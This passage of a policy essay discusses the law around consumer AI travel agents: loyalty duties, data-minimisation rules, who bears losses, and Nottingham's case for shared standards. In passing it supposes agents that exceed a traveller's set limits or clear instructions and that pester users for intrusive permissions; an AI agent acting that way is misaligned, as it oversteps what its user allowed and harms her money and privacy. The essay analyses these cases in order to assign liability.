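It is hard to say what loyalty requires when users want several things at once. A cheaper room farther from the centre isn't clearly better, and courts would struggle to review every ranking. Free assistants also need income, and a ban on all commissions might leave only paid ones. A narrower duty would be easier to enforce. It would bar the provider from letting payments affect the ranking and from using the traveller's data against her, for example by revealing her price limit to sellers. Consumer Reports' *The Future of Consumer-Authorized AI Agents* describes a workshop with Google, OpenAI, Microsoft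 and Visa. Participants strongly agreed that consumers need protection from surveillance, dynamic pricing and unauthorized actions, but companies can agree to that without accepting liability for it.

Limits on onward sharing are better established. Under the GDPR, a company may use only the data it needs for its purpose, even if it has consent. Maryland's privacy law, in force since October 2025, limits collection to what is reasonably necessary for the product the consumer requested. Such rules suit long chains of services because a company three services away can follow them without knowing what the traveller saw or clicked. A fraud-scoring service needs her card details but not her passport number, whatever the tool server's terms say. However, each company makes the first judgement about what it needs, and that judgement may go unchecked.

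A default liability rule would decide who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* treats the question of who is liable as open, and providers have tried to settle it in their contracts. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that some providers disclaim responsibility for purchases, though courts may refuse to enforce terms that put all liability on the user.

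Rida would let a European user whose agent exceeded clear instructions bring a claim against the agent's provider, either under the contract or under product liability law, which now expressly covers software. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, cover only injury, damaged property and destroyed data. A bad hotel booking is a purely financial loss and a leaked passport number is a privacy violation, so neither would be enough by itself to support a claim under these rules.

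The GDPR helps more with the passport number. When several companies take part in the same unlawful processing, each can owe the victim full compensation unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. The traveller could then claim from the company she knows, which could recover a share from the others. She would still have to prove that she suffered harm.

A workable default for purchases would assign losses according to the records of what limits the user set and who received them. The provider would bear the loss if its agent exceeded a limit, unless a merchant or bank had received that limit and ignored it, in which case the merchant or bank would bear the loss. The user would bear the risk of choices within her limits, such as the dormitory, unless the provider had steered her there. Providers would probably respond with higher prices and more approval prompts, and the extra prompts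 would be a drawback because people read them poorly. But it still makes sense to hold the provider responsible for its agent's errors because, unlike the traveller, it can test the agent on thousands of bookings.

### Shared standards or individual agreements

All of this assumes that each user, provider and service works out its own terms. In *What's Missing in the 'Agentic' Story*, Mark Nottingham (2026) argues that the web became usable because people didn't have to do this. A browser lets a site show pages and run limited programs, but not read the files on the user's computer. Standards bodies negotiate these limits in the open, several browsers compete, and every user gets the same terms. Nottingham calls this a form of collective bargaining. If people had to negotiate with each site, they would give up from exhaustion, as cookie banners show.

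AI agents have no comparable role. Since no standard defines what an agent may do, the user can't be sure that it works for her, and the services it contacts can't predict what it will do with their data. Nottingham thinks isolating the agent's code doesn't solve this, because agents could still pester users for intrusive permissions until the users agreed. He suggests standard tools with built-in constraints that people would come to regard as normal.

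Nottingham admits that browsers have failed too, and that it is hard to set limits while people are still exploring what agents can do. That difficulty is the best argument for leaving the matter to consent and contract. Two travellers may want opposite things from an assistant, and a standard written now could prevent uses that nobody has thought of yet. Contract law has been applied to new technology before, and UETA has covered software for over two decades without a rule for each kind of program. Nottingham himself expects agents to do well inside companies and between companies and their suppliers, because contracts will regulate the agents' behaviour.

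In those settings, the parties know each other, can afford lawyers and can stop doing business. The traveller has a contract with the company behind her assistant, and perhaps with the aggregator and the hotel, but not with the fraud-scoring service or the analytics firm. She has never heard of those two companies, so she can't threaten to leave them. With companies like these, a shared rule would protect her better than another agreement. For example, a standard booking tool could let only the hotel read the passport field unless the traveller decided otherwise.

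Such a standard would still let her make choices she can understand before she puts her phone away, such as the price, the place and whether to make an exception. The harder problem is getting companies to adopt it, since some of the companies writing it would have to give up data.
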